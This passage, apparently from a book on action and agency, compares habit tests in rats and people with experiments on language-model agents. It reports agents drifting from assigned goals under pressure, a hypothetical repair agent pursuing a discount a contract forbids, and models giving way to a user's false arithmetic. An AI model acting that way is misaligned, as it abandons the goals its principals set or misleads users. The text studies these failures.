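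Goals may still be vague. A mouse that has only encountered one kind of cheese may have no settled preference between cheddar and mozzarella, and then there is no answer to which it wants. But it can be true that the mouse wants cheese and not sawdust, just as some people are definitely tall although nobody can say exactly where tallness begins.

There may likewise be no single correct way to state the repair agent's goal, which could be to fix the discount, to make the test pass or to satisfy the owner. These goals lead to the same edits as long as the test is right. If the owner finds that the test expects the wrong total and tells the agent, the goals lead to different edits. Which edit the agent makes doesn't depend on how anyone describes the agent.

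## How can a test tell guided behaviour from reactive behaviour?

To find out whether the repair agent is trying to get the discount right or only to make the test pass, the bookshop's owner can change how much one of those outcomes is worth and watch the agent's next edits. Psychologists face the same problem with a rat that presses a lever for food. The rat may be pressing to get the food, or the sight of the lever may trigger a movement that has produced food before. Both explanations predict the same behaviour as long as the rat is hungry and the food is good.

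### Making the outcome worthless

Adams and Dickinson (1981) introduced the standard test of outcome devaluation in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them a second kind whether or not they pressed. They then made one group averse to the food it had worked for, and a control group averse to the free food. The usual method is to let a rat eat the food and then make it ill with an injection of lithium chloride. Finally, they returned the rats to the lever but delivered no food. The rats that were averse to the food they had worked for pressed less than the control group.

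A later check confirmed that both groups had developed about equally strong aversions, so illness or a general loss of appetite can't explain the difference. The groups differed only in whether the food they now disliked was the one that pressing had produced. The rats must therefore have learned which food pressing produced. According to de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, to pass, a rat must know that pressing produces the food and be able to use the food's present value to decide whether to press. *Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits* adds that someone may have both pieces of information and still fail to combine them.

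The experimenters withhold the food during the test because a rat could otherwise learn from it. A rat that pressed out of habit would soon press less because pressing now produced food that tasted disgusting, even if getting the food had never been its goal.

An experiment in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) shows how much it matters whether the reward is present during the test. Thirsty rats learned to do two things in a row for sugar water, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. One group then got an injection straight after drinking, which put them off the sugar water. The other group got it six hours later, too late to have that effect. In a test without sugar water, the rats that had been put off it did the second action less than the other group, but did the first action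 just as much. When the sugar water was brought back, they soon cut down on both. Someone who had seen only that last session would have concluded that both actions depended on what the sugar water was worth.

### Two levers

The arithmetic is easiest to follow in a machine. Suppose lever A yields food worth 10 with probability 0.8, and lever B yields sugar worth 6 with probability 0.8. After plenty of training, a model-free system has stored these values:

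lever A: 0.8 × 10 = 8

lever B: 0.8 × 6 = 4.8

The model-free system presses A. A planner stores the probability and worth of each outcome separately, multiplies them before each choice, and also presses A. If the food then becomes worthless, the model-free system still has 8 stored for A, so it presses A on the first trial. The planner, once told of the change, calculates 0.8 × 0 = 0 for A and 4.8 for B, so it presses B.

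The difference can disappear after a single trial. If the model-free system moves its stored value halfway towards the reward it has just received, pressing A for worthless food lowers A's value from 8 to 4, below B's 4.8. On the second trial it too presses B, and an experimenter who counted presses over twenty trials could hardly tell the two systems apart.

Withholding the food doesn't prevent this by itself, because getting nothing is also a reward of 0. But a control system whose food is still good would also get nothing, and its value for A would fall in the same way, so what happens during the test can't explain a difference between the two. An experimenter can also switch learning off in a machine, but with rats she has to compare groups and look closely at the early presses. Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues warn in *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not* that all pressing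 dies away in such a test, so researchers can reach different conclusions from the same rats by analysing a shorter or longer stretch of the test.

The planner switches only because somebody told it about the food. Otherwise, its table would still list the food's worth as 10, and it would press A as the model-free system does. Rats seem to have a similar limitation. When Balleine and colleagues let some of their rats taste the sugar water again between the illness and the test, those rats did less of the first action too. In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, rats that were no longer very hungry pressed as much as hungry ones, unless they had already eaten the pellets in that less hungry state. This is not a general rule, because the psychologist Robert Rescorla found that rats could pass the test without tasting the food again. Still, an animal that goes on pressing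 may not have found out that it no longer likes the food.

Gillan, Otto and colleagues (2015), in *Model-based learning protects against forming habits*, tested whether the link between planning and devaluation holds in people. Ninety people recruited online played two games, one for gold coins and one for silver, in which each choice cost a cent. Their choices showed how far they relied on a model of which actions lead to which outcomes. After 200 trials, the researchers stopped showing the results of each choice. Four trials later, they announced that the container for one kind of coin was full, so collecting more of those coins would earn nothing. Players whose earlier choices had been more model-based were better at no longer paying for the worthless coins. Model-free learning showed no such relation.

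### Breaking the link between action and outcome

Contingency degradation leaves the outcome as good as ever, but makes it equally likely with or without the action. The usual measure, which *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation* also uses, is the difference between two probabilities:

Δ*P* = *P*(outcome | action) − *P*(outcome | no action)

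Suppose food follows a press of lever A with probability 0.8, and arrives with probability 0.1 in periods without a press. Pressing then raises the probability of food by 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. If the experimenter increases the supply of free food until it also arrives with probability 0.8, the difference falls to 0.8 − 0.8 = 0. The rat still wants the food and still gets it after eight presses in ten. But it would get just as much without pressing, so if it presses for the sake of the food, it should stop.

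A rat given free food might also press less because it is full or distracted. To rule this out, the procedure in *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure* used two levers, one for grain pellets and one for chocolate. In each second, a press had a 1 in 20 chance of earning a pellet. The experimenters then gave away one kind of pellet, say grain, with the same 1 in 20 chance in every second without a press, whichever lever was available. The rats received free grain in both cases, but it made only the grain lever pointless. If they press less on the grain lever than on the chocolate lever, fullness or distraction does not explain the difference.

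A rat can only learn about the new arrangement by experiencing it, which brings back the problem that the experimenters avoided by withholding food. If a model-free system also stores a value for doing nothing, that value will rise until pressing has no advantage. *Thalamocortical and corticothalamic pathways differentially contribute to goal-directed behaviors in the rat* describes rats given a drug in a study of connections between the thalamus and the cortex. While food was still arriving, they adjusted to the change as well as untreated rats did. In a later choice test without food, the untreated rats still favoured the lever that had affected whether food arrived, but the treated rats did not. It is therefore most informative to let the animal learn about the new arrangement first and then test it without any outcome that could correct its behaviour.

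### Is a habit something that happens to you?

Both tests are close to Frankfurt's idea that an agent guides her movements if she would adjust or stop them when circumstances changed. But neither test solves the problem of action, because habits don't fit a division in which behaviour that passes is something the agent does and behaviour that fails merely happens to her.

Watson and colleagues mention drivers who set out to visit a friend at the weekend and find themselves on the way to work. Such a driver fails a kind of devaluation test, since she heads for her office when she has no use for it. Yet she still guides the car, stopping at red lights and keeping to her lane, so her driving is unlike the reflex kick when a doctor taps someone's knee. Failing the test shows that her behaviour is reactive with respect to one outcome, but it doesn't show whether she controls it in other respects.

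This is also a problem for the causal theory, which says that what makes an event an action is the mental states that cause it. *Solution to the Problem of Action*, a page of lecture notes from Philosophical Issues in Behavioural Science, suggests that the theory might work if every action came from one kind of process, but that it looks less promising if habitual and goal-directed processes both produce actions. It proposes instead that an event is an action if it occurs because certain problems have been solved, or appear to have been, such as which outcomes are achievable and by what means. On that view, a habit might count as action because earlier learning had solved the problem. The notes call this proposal "almost certainly incorrect". A causal theorist can also reply that the driver's intention to drive somewhere was still a cause. Still, an account that excluded all habits would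 imply that people are passive for much of the day.

### Giving the tests to a language agent

Schulz and Scheuber (2026) give the most detailed plan for a machine version of devaluation in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* They wanted to know what experiments on AI agents could reveal about human disorders, and used compulsive behaviour as a worked example. In their design, which they have not yet carried out, an agent earns rewards by giving particular responses to particular cues. One copy trains briefly and an identical copy trains much longer. The experimenter then makes an outcome worthless, either by silently setting its reward to zero in a separate phase or by telling the agent that it no longer has value. The test gives no feedback, so the agent cannot learn from it. Because the copies started out identical, any reliable difference between them must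 come from their training.

Telling the agent that circumstances have changed tests something different from letting it find out. Suppose the bookshop ends its offer of 10 per cent off three books while the repair is under way. If the owner writes "stop working on the discount", an agent that stops has followed an instruction. If she writes only that the offer has ended, the agent has to work out that the repair is now pointless. The test is harder if nobody tells the agent and the offer's end date is in a notice in one of the shop's files. To pass, the agent then has to recognise that a notice it has come across is relevant to its task.

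A failure is harder to interpret in the last case, because the agent may never have opened the file. The experimenter should check that the notice reached the text the network received, which corresponds to letting the rat taste the food again. She should also have the software return a neutral acknowledgement after each edit instead of the test result, because the agent could learn from results in its thread.

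**Answers already in the training text.** Language models are trained on text that describes devaluation experiments with rats and levers. A model told that the food is now worthless might stop pressing because such descriptions usually continue that way. Schulz and Scheuber suggest measuring this risk by asking models from other developers to forecast the result from the experiment's materials. They tried this on a study in which GPT-4 scored as highly anxious on a questionnaire after being given accounts of traumatic events, and as less anxious after a relaxation exercise. Three models from other developers, when asked how a person would score, predicted the direction and size of both changes. The study therefore can't show whether GPT-4 was in an anxious state or was producing a plausible continuation of the text. None of the 43 studies they reviewed had used a forecast or a comparable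 check to rule out this explanation for a model trained on text.

When the change comes from training and not from the prompt, they recommend comparing the agent with a "told copy", the same model without the training, which is given a description of the training to read. If the copy behaves like the trained agent, the result could have come from the description alone. The experimenter first has to show that the copy can use such a description in another task, because a small model might ignore it.

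These checks are stricter than a test of guidance needs to be. Schulz and Scheuber want to know whether a machine shares a particular process with people. An agent that learned from books to abandon pointless work may not share that process, but it could still guide its behaviour, just as someone who learned to cook from books can adjust the seasoning. The danger for a test of guidance is that the model knows how a famous experiment is expected to end but can't do the same in an unfamiliar task. A notice about a discontinued offer is therefore a better test than a lever, though forecasts would still help to show how predictable the right response was.

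**Inability.** *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that an agent may fail consistently because it lacks a capability, not because its behaviour has no goal. An agent that keeps repairing the discount may be unable to tell from the date that the offer has ended. Schulz and Scheuber distinguish an ability, which is what a machine can do when the situation calls for it, from a disposition, which is what it does when its abilities are intact. The owner could ask a copy of the agent whether the offer is still running and whether the repair still matters. If the copy answers correctly and the agent keeps editing anyway, the agent has the knowledge but isn't using it.

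Even then, habit is only one explanation. Watson and colleagues list others for animals and people, including confusion, exploring what else might work, and experiments too small to detect a real difference. The behaviour may also serve a goal that the experimenter hasn't thought of. Regular cinemagoers tend to eat popcorn even when it is stale, which looks like a habit, but the psychologist Jan De Houwer has suggested that they may eat it because popcorn completes the evening out. The repair agent might finish the discount function in case the shop revives the offer. To test this, the owner could tell it that the shop will delete the function tonight.

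A simple task can often be solved in several ways, some of which involve no representation of the outcome. An agent that has read that lever A gives food, and then reads that food is worthless, might avoid A only because it tends to avoid anything mentioned near bad news. Lowering the food's value by different amounts can test for this. If the value drops from 10 to 7, lever A is still worth 0.8 × 7 = 5.6, so the agent should keep pressing it. If the value drops to 5, A is worth only 4, and the agent should switch to lever B. An agent that was only avoiding bad news would leave A in both cases.

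Animals, too, could do less of an action without considering what it leads to. Balleine and colleagues attribute the fall in the rats' second action, the one just before the sugar water, to a process in which cues associated with the outcome directly encourage or discourage a response.

A more sophisticated shortcut stores how often each later situation tends to follow each action, and multiplies these frequencies by the situations' current values. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* explains how a system can learn such predictions with much the same trial-and-error updates as model-free systems. With this method, the earlier robot that learned to take the right-hand door to a room with a chest would store that the door tends to lead to the chest, but no plan of the route. If the chest became worthless, the robot would change doors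 at once, since, as *Reward Bases* notes, the new values are easy to recompute. If someone swapped the rooms behind the doors, its stored predictions would be wrong until it had tried the doors again. The robot represents the outcome, but it passes the devaluation test without working through the steps that lead there. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes a way to separate the two abilities in people. In one condition, the researchers swapped the rewards at the end of two sequences of pictures. In another, they left the rewards alone and swapped the last picture of each sequence.

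### Responding to value, to causes and to reasons

Sensitivity to an outcome's value is the least demanding of three grades of responsiveness. A system may also respond to whether its action brings the outcome about. Beyond that, it may respond to reasons for or against having the goal at all. For the repair agent, the three could look like this:

| | What the experimenter changes | A pass supports | A failure supports, if the agent knew of the change and could have adapted |
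|---|---|---|---|
| **Value** | The shop ends the offer | The agent selects edits partly for what they achieve and what that is worth | A familiar task triggers the edits, whatever they are now worth |
| **Causation** | Another program keeps rewriting the discount function, so the total is the same with or without the agent's edits | The agent keeps track of what its own edits bring about | The agent repeats what has usually come before success |
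| **Reasons** | A contract in the files turns out to forbid discounts on these books | The agent can reconsider a goal that somebody gave it | The agent pursues its goal competently but can't question it |

*Agentic World Modeling* (2026) recommends a related check on whether a system's predictions depend on its actions. The experimenter runs two sequences of actions from the same starting point, changing a single step, and measures how far the results diverge. If the agent operates a desktop computer, she can interrupt it with a pop-up window or a network failure and see whether it makes a new plan or keeps clicking. Most benchmarks record only how often an agent succeeds, and an agent can succeed often without ever facing a situation where its usual actions stop working.

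The idea of responsiveness to reasons comes from the theory of moral responsibility, where John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued in 1998 that people are responsible for an action only if a process that responds to reasons produced it. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, objects that in an AI system it is unclear which mechanism produced an action and what would make that mechanism sensitive to reasons. He therefore proposes a criterion that an experimenter can apply from outside the system. A system has a "meta-reflective capacity" towards a goal if, when its limitations change, it still pursues the goal as well as they allow, changing its strategy where necessary. For example, a chess program that gets more time to think should stop using a rule of thumb that was best for quick decisions.

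Fleig-Goldstein claims that this capacity is both necessary and sufficient for being committed to a norm, and that commitments come in degrees. A vegan who gives in only when she is very hungry is more committed than one who also gives in when refusing would be impolite, because anything that would break the first vegan's commitment would also break the second's, but not the reverse. If one gave in only to hunger and the other only to politeness, he thinks there would be no general way to rank them.

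With a language model, the easiest way to add a difficulty is to put something misleading in the prompt. In his examples, GPT-3 often gave way when a user insisted that 3 + 3 is 7, but the later GPT-4 did not. He counts GPT-4's resistance as a limited commitment to arithmetic. An image generator failed in a different way when a user asked for a room without an elephant. After the user complained about the elephant in the picture, it apologised and drew another elephant.

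The criterion measures how well a system holds on to a goal, but responding to reasons sometimes means giving a goal up. Suppose the repair agent has read the contract and still finds increasingly ingenious ways to give the forbidden discount as obstacles arise. Fleig-Goldstein would have to say it is strongly committed to the discount. He could fairly add that it lacks a commitment to keeping contracts, and that this is the commitment to test. But his criterion then depends on the experimenter choosing the right norm, and it doesn't by itself distinguish steadfastness from stubbornness.

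A matched pair of cases would help distinguish guided from reactive behaviour. Suppose three books at £10 each should cost £27 under a shop's 10% discount. In one case, a customer insists, without evidence, that the total should be £28. In the other, the shop's new price list replaces the percentage discount with a flat £2 off, which also makes the total £28. Only the price list is a good reason to change the total, so an agent that changes it both times is merely compliant, and one that never changes it is stubborn. The experimenter also has to check the edits themselves, because the agent might write that the customer is mistaken and change the total anyway.

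### Why the results don't establish a mind

A very small program could pass the devaluation test with the two levers. It needs a probability and a value for each lever, and an instruction to multiply each pair and choose the lever with the larger result. If it also counts how often food arrives without a press, it can pass the contingency test. Either these few numbers amount to beliefs and desires, which would take a philosophical argument to establish, or a system can pass the tests without having beliefs or desires. Replacing the program with a large neural network makes the behaviour harder to explain but doesn't change what passing the tests shows.

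Failure doesn't show that a mind is absent either. Watson and colleagues describe an experiment in which about two thirds of the participants responded roughly as often for a food reward that had lost its value as for one that had kept it. These people had minds, but they may have been acting out of habit, and they might have passed with more time or a different reward.

Dickinson and the psychologist Cecilia Heyes hoped to use such experiments to decide when an animal's behaviour should be explained by beliefs and desires. They wanted evidence that an animal's belief about what its action achieves combines rationally with a desire for the result. But in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, Heyes and Dickinson (1995) replied to critics that they did not assume a single experiment could definitively refute a hypothesis. A series of varied tests can make simpler explanations less and less plausible,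 especially if the system also weighs reasons it has never encountered before. It would then be reasonable to say that something in the system functions as beliefs and desires.

Fleig-Goldstein stays neutral on whether responsibility also requires such states inside the system, and he accepts that his criterion applies very widely. He imagines a smart toaster that makes toast even when someone has unplugged it, fetches bread from the bread box, and orders more online if the box is empty. He calls it committed to toasting, but far too weakly to be responsible for anything. Whether it also wants to make toast depends on whether a state that functions as a desire is a desire, and testing the toaster with more obstacles would not settle that.

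## How do language-model agents behave when circumstances change?

Schulz and Scheuber have not yet run their devaluation test on AI agents, but other researchers have run similar experiments. They change the odds, the goal or the way the options are presented while a model is working, and see what it does next. None of these researchers set out to test Frankfurt's idea of guidance, so we have to ask whether each result bears on responsiveness to value, to causation or to reasons.

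### Do models use the abilities they have?

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to distinguish a model's lack of ability from its failure to use an ability it has. They define goal-directedness as how far a model uses its abilities towards a goal it has been given. Their measure does not determine whether the model represents the goal internally.

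The models worked in a text-based world of three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres tall. They could measure a block as often as they liked, but each reading was typically off by about a tenth of the block's height. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks.

To find out what a model could achieve, the researchers first gave it the measuring on its own. They asked for the height of a single block and recorded the error. They then simulated a builder with exactly this skill. The simulation adds one of the recorded errors to each block's true height, picks the two blocks that now seem tallest and notes how tall their tower really is. After 10,000 repetitions, the average shows how well the model would do if it always measured as carefully as it can. The score is:

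goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

Suppose two blocks picked at random make a tower of 15 centimetres on average, the simulated builder reaches 17, and the model reaches 16.5. The model's score is (16.5 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.75. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it does as well as its measurements allow.

In other tasks, the model had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. Sometimes it only had to name the best division, and sometimes it also had to build the towers. During building, one move in five went wrong at random, and one status report in five came with an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. The hardest task combined measuring, planning and building.

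Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and most fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and continued without remeasuring. GPT-4o built towers almost perfectly when building was the whole task, but it did no better than the other models when it also had to plan them.

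These results show a gap between what the models can do and what they tend to do, but they don't show that the models were acting out of habit. The researchers acknowledge that training may have given the models competing aims, such as keeping their outputs short. Someone who measures a wall only once before hanging a picture, because measuring again isn't worth the trouble, is still guiding her own actions.

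The researchers looked for such a trade-off by changing how much the result mattered, telling Gemini 2.0 Flash either to "really go for it" or that its answer didn't matter. Encouragement improved its towers and discouragement made them worse, but even with encouragement it performed well below its ability. This is only slight evidence that the model responds to value, because it may have learned from human writing that discouraged people do poor work.

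The researchers also tested persistence by counting how many measurements a model took when it could stop at any time, and by making a tower of 15 blocks fall to see whether the model would rebuild it. Everitt and colleagues warn that the number of measurements can't distinguish habitual from deliberate behaviour. An eleventh command to measure block A may just continue the pattern of the first ten, as with GPT-5's repeated potions, even though we would take such persistence in a person as a sign of commitment. The weaker models in particular sometimes got stuck in such loops. An experimenter could check by telling the model the block's exact height halfway through. If the model was measuring to find out the height, it should stop.

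Newer models have replaced all eight models tested. The researchers also left out reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer, because these often made up the block world's replies instead of waiting for them. The scores are therefore weak evidence about current agents, though the method would work just as well on them.

### When the better option changes

*Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026) tested language models in a game whose odds changed during play. The model played a space explorer who chose between two planets 250 times, winning or losing 100 gold coins each time. In some phases, planet E won 80 per cent of the time and planet V 20 per cent. In others, the odds were reversed or each planet won half the time. The prompt listed every earlier choice and result,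 and warned that the odds might change but not when. The model had to answer with one letter and no explanation.

DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 each played 200 games in which the phases followed a fixed order and 200 in which the order was random. The researchers recorded how often a player stayed with a planet after a win and how often it shifted after a loss. They also measured perseveration, the number of visits for which a player kept choosing the planet that used to be better after the odds had reversed. With the random order, the averages were as follows, with human data for reference:

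| | Shifted after a loss | Perseveration, in visits | Wins out of 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | 50% | 3 | 137 |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 21% | 10 | 136 |
| **GPT-5.2** | 21% | 11 | 131 |
| **DeepSeek-V3.2** | 4% | 27 | 118 |

All three models stayed after more than 93 per cent of their wins.

Staying after a loss is sometimes right, because even the better planet loses one visit in five. Suppose a player puts the odds that E is the better planet at 9 to 1. A loss is four times as likely on the worse planet, so one loss reduces the odds to 9 to 4, which still favours staying. A second loss in a row reduces them to 9 to 16, which favours leaving. This calculation leaves out the phases in which the planets are equal. By this calculation, people who shift after half their losses may be a little hasty, but Gemini and GPT-5.2 were slow to shift.

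DeepSeek hardly reacted to losses. No phase lasted longer than 16 visits, so many of its runs must have continued through further changes in the odds. With the fixed order it won only 84 visits, while tossing a coin would win 125 on average. The rules also penalized players who rarely switched, because a phase ended early once a player was mostly choosing the better planet. A player who always chose the same planet therefore left its good phases quickly and stayed in its bad ones for their full length.

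To describe these differences, Wang and colleagues fitted the trial-and-error formula that model-free learners use, with one learning rate for wins and another for losses. With the fixed order, DeepSeek's rates were 0.42 for wins and 0.03 for losses. A win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, so if a planet has a stored value of 0.5, a loss changes it by 0.03 × (−1 − 0.5), which lowers it to about 0.46. With the human rate for losses, 0.76, it would drop to about −0.64. Gemini learned equally fast from wins and losses, though more slowly than people did, and it picked the planet with the higher value much more consistently. The researchers caution that these numbers summarise choices and shouldn't be taken as literal measurements of a psychological process.

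The coins were worth the same throughout, and only the choice likely to yield them changed, so the experiment tests how a model responds to the results of its actions. DeepSeek did badly on this test, though its failure may be weak evidence about agents that can reason in writing before they choose. Success is weak evidence too, because the models kept receiving results, and a system that only stores the values of past actions would also have changed planets eventually. The total score is a poor measure of flexibility, since Gemini won almost as often as people did but stuck to the wrong planet more than three times as long.

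### Does being nudged count against guidance?

Some changes affect only how a choice looks, or which option is easiest to take. A nudge is a way of presenting options that tends to steer people towards one of them, such as a pre-ticked box on a form. In *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026) compared 14 models with people in a game about baskets of prizes. Players know how many points each kind of prize is worth, but not how many of each kind are in each basket. They can pay to reveal these numbers one at a time before they choose a basket.

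The game had three main kinds of nudge:

- A default is a basket that the player can accept straight away. It contains the most prizes, whatever they are worth, so it is often a good choice but not always the best.
- A suggestion recommends a basket that the researchers picked at random and reveals one high number in it, either before or after the player has made a choice.
- Highlighting makes one kind of prize cheaper to look up, at 1 point instead of 3. It is best to start there if that prize is the most valuable.

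People playing the game chose an option 51 per cent of the time when it wasn't presented as the default, and 88 per cent of the time when it was. GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, Claude 3 Haiku and o3 Mini always chose the default when the game offered one. People accepted 35 per cent of early suggestions and 25 per cent of late ones. Many models accepted between 42 and 77 per cent of late suggestions, while o3 Mini accepted 7 per cent.

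The highlighting results are the most useful for judging whether agents guide their own actions, because the researchers compared cases where following the nudge was best with cases where it wasn't. People started with the highlighted prize 94 per cent of the time when that was best and 57 per cent of the time when it wasn't. Gemini 1.5 Pro started with it every time, even when that wasn't best, while Claude 3 Haiku almost never did, even when it was.

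The stronger reasoning models o3, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet didn't differ significantly from people on any of these measures. GPT-5's results depended on how much it reasoned before acting. At the lowest reasoning setting it accepted 99 per cent of defaults, while at the medium setting it accepted fewer than people did, at over 100 times the cost. The network was the same at both settings, so anyone assessing how well GPT-5 controls its choices has to specify which setting it used.

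The fact that nudges affect models' choices doesn't show that models don't guide them, because the same reasoning would rule out guidance in much of what people do. A shopper who buys the cereal at eye level has been nudged, but she still steers her trolley and can put the box back, unlike a sleeping patient whose arm a nurse lifts. Accepting a default can also be a sensible way to save effort. And people don't always adjust to whether a nudge is helpful. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025) reports that people accepted defaults about equally often whether or not the default was the best option.

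A response counts against guidance if it stays the same when following the nudge stops being worthwhile. By this standard, Gemini 1.5 Pro's first move was reactive, because it did not change with the value of the information. People's first moves were partly guided, since they started with the highlighted prize much less often when it was a poor place to start. Gemini's failure concerns only the first move, and a player who starts with the wrong prize can still reveal other numbers and end up with the right basket.

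The difference doesn't show up in earnings. When a default was offered, people averaged 175 points and nearly all the models averaged between 175 and 179, including those that accepted the default every time.

Similar effects appear in more realistic settings. The MIT Media Lab ran more than 80,000 trials in which 17 agents shopped online, and found that prices, ratings, nudges and the order of products affected the agents far more than they affect people. If a user mentioned a tight budget, the agents treated it almost as a strict rule. That may be what the user wants, but it may also mean missing a much better product that costs a few pence more. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) studied agents that operate a graphical interface. They chose a preselected product about 92 per cent of the time without reasoning and 86 per cent of the time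 with a lot of it, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. However, more reasoning appeared to make them more susceptible to social influence.

### Keeping a goal and giving it up

Over a long task, an agent can gradually lose its goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied this in a simulated investment fund. They gave an agent a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, and then sent it news stories and emails containing pressure to pursue profit, but no instruction to change its goal. They measured drift as the fall in the share of its budget that the agent invested in line with its goal, compared with a run without the pressure. If the share falls from 80 to 60 per cent, drift is 0.2.

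When the prompt only stated the goal, the four models drifted from the emissions goal by 0.25 to 0.37 and from the profit goal by 0.51 to 0.93. They drifted much less when told it was their only goal. But a steady agent may just be repeating its first response, so the more revealing test required the agent to change what it was doing. It pursued profit for a set period, supposedly as a step towards reducing emissions, and then had to return to the emissions goal by itself.

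GPT-4o mini often failed to return to its original goal after only 16 rounds of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet returned almost perfectly after 64 rounds, or over 90,000 tokens. Agents were generally better at buying the right shares than at selling the wrong ones they already held.

Arike and colleagues suspected that the agents were continuing the pattern of their own earlier actions. To test this, they replaced the record of those actions with random strings, and found that longer strings led to more drift. A single token repeated to the same length had much less effect, so distance from the original instruction doesn't seem to explain the drift. They call the evidence for their explanation only suggestive because most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant.

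A year later, *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B. These models hardly drifted over 30 rounds of pressure. Each model then received the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and took over for ten more rounds. Qwen and the standard version of Gemini continued to drift, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the right goal. Claude with reasoning usually identified that goal but didn't fully return to it. When a model can state the goal but still doesn't sell the wrong shares, the problem is its control over its actions rather than its knowledge of the goal.

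One of their tests comes close to outcome devaluation. After an agent had pursued profit for 15 rounds, the researchers edited its original instructions to make the goal minimising emissions, without sending a message about the change. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen and Claude without reasoning consistently kept pursuing profit, though Claude with reasoning usually switched. Profit no longer served the agent's goal, so continuing to pursue it suggests that the earlier pattern influenced the agent more than the outcome's present value did. The network received the new goal, but the agent may not have recognised that the goal had changed. Menon and colleagues also leave open the possibility that it saw the new goal but gave more weight to the record of earlier rounds.

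Another test, set in a simulated emergency department, shows why it isn't always good to keep a goal. The agent had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, however ill they were. A critically ill patient had a 20 per cent chance of dying in each round of waiting, and messages from the administration urged the agent to treat the sickest first. Most of the newer models kept to the instruction, which counts as low drift. But the deaths were a reason to reconsider the goal, so low drift here could be a failure to respond to reasons. The agent might also have treated the deaths as fictional, or thought that it had no authority to change the hospital's policy. The drift score doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

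### Exploring an unfamiliar world

In all these experiments, the agent starts with a goal. In ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like environments from the ARC Prize Foundation, the agent has to find out what the goal is. The foundation's earlier tests were puzzles of the kind that Wong cited as a reason to doubt ChatGPT's agency. The player works out how one coloured grid becomes another and applies the rule to a new grid. By July 2026, the model Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5 per cent on the original set, according to the foundation's *Claude Opus 5*.

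The low scores were good evidence that the models of the time lacked an ability. But both the low and the high scores are weak evidence about whether a model can guide its own actions, because the model sees a few examples and gives an answer, and nothing happens along the way that it has to adjust to.

The interactive environments test adaptation more directly. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that the player gets no instructions or stated objective. It has to explore, predict what its actions will do, identify a state worth reaching and plan how to get there. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) says that the scoring is meant to compare how efficiently people and machines use their actions. A player that tries everything at random should therefore score poorly even if it eventually succeeds.

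Scores on ARC-AGI-3 have risen very fast. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that the best language models scored 0 per cent on a preview of the test, while people scored 100 per cent. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, the best model scored 0.5 per cent when the full version came out in March 2026, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30 per cent in July. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation reports that this model scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard surrounding software and, on the same day in September, 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the text the model receives.

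These results are evidence that the systems can find out what their actions do and use what they find, even in unfamiliar surroundings where they couldn't repeat a routine. The gap between Astra's two scores also suggests that this ability depends on the network and its software together. Keeping track of what has already happened is part of controlling what to do next, and here much of the difference came from the software.

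Methodical exploration can also achieve a lot without a language model. The 2025 study of the preview used a program that kept a map of the states it had visited and tried the most promising actions in each. Without any training, it did much better than the language models of the time. Its method of controlling exploration was simple, so we can't judge how sophisticated a system's control is from its score alone. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) collected recordings of people thinking aloud as they learned these environments, to compare them with language models. It reports that new software built around the models has brought strong results on the public environments. Developers can study those in advance, so success on hidden environments is better evidence that a system can cope with surprises.

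### Whose control do long tasks show?

Most of these games are short compared with the work people now give agents. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a task by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate. Menon and colleagues mention a 2025 study that found the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR estimated it at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. A correction in March 2026 lowered the figures for recent models by up to a fifth. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview with a horizon of at least 16 hours, but warned that its tasks can't reliably measure longer horizons.

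A model with a horizon of 16 hours fails half of the tasks that would take a person 16 hours, so people can't rely on it for tasks of that length. The model may work much faster than a person and finish such a task in far less than 16 hours.

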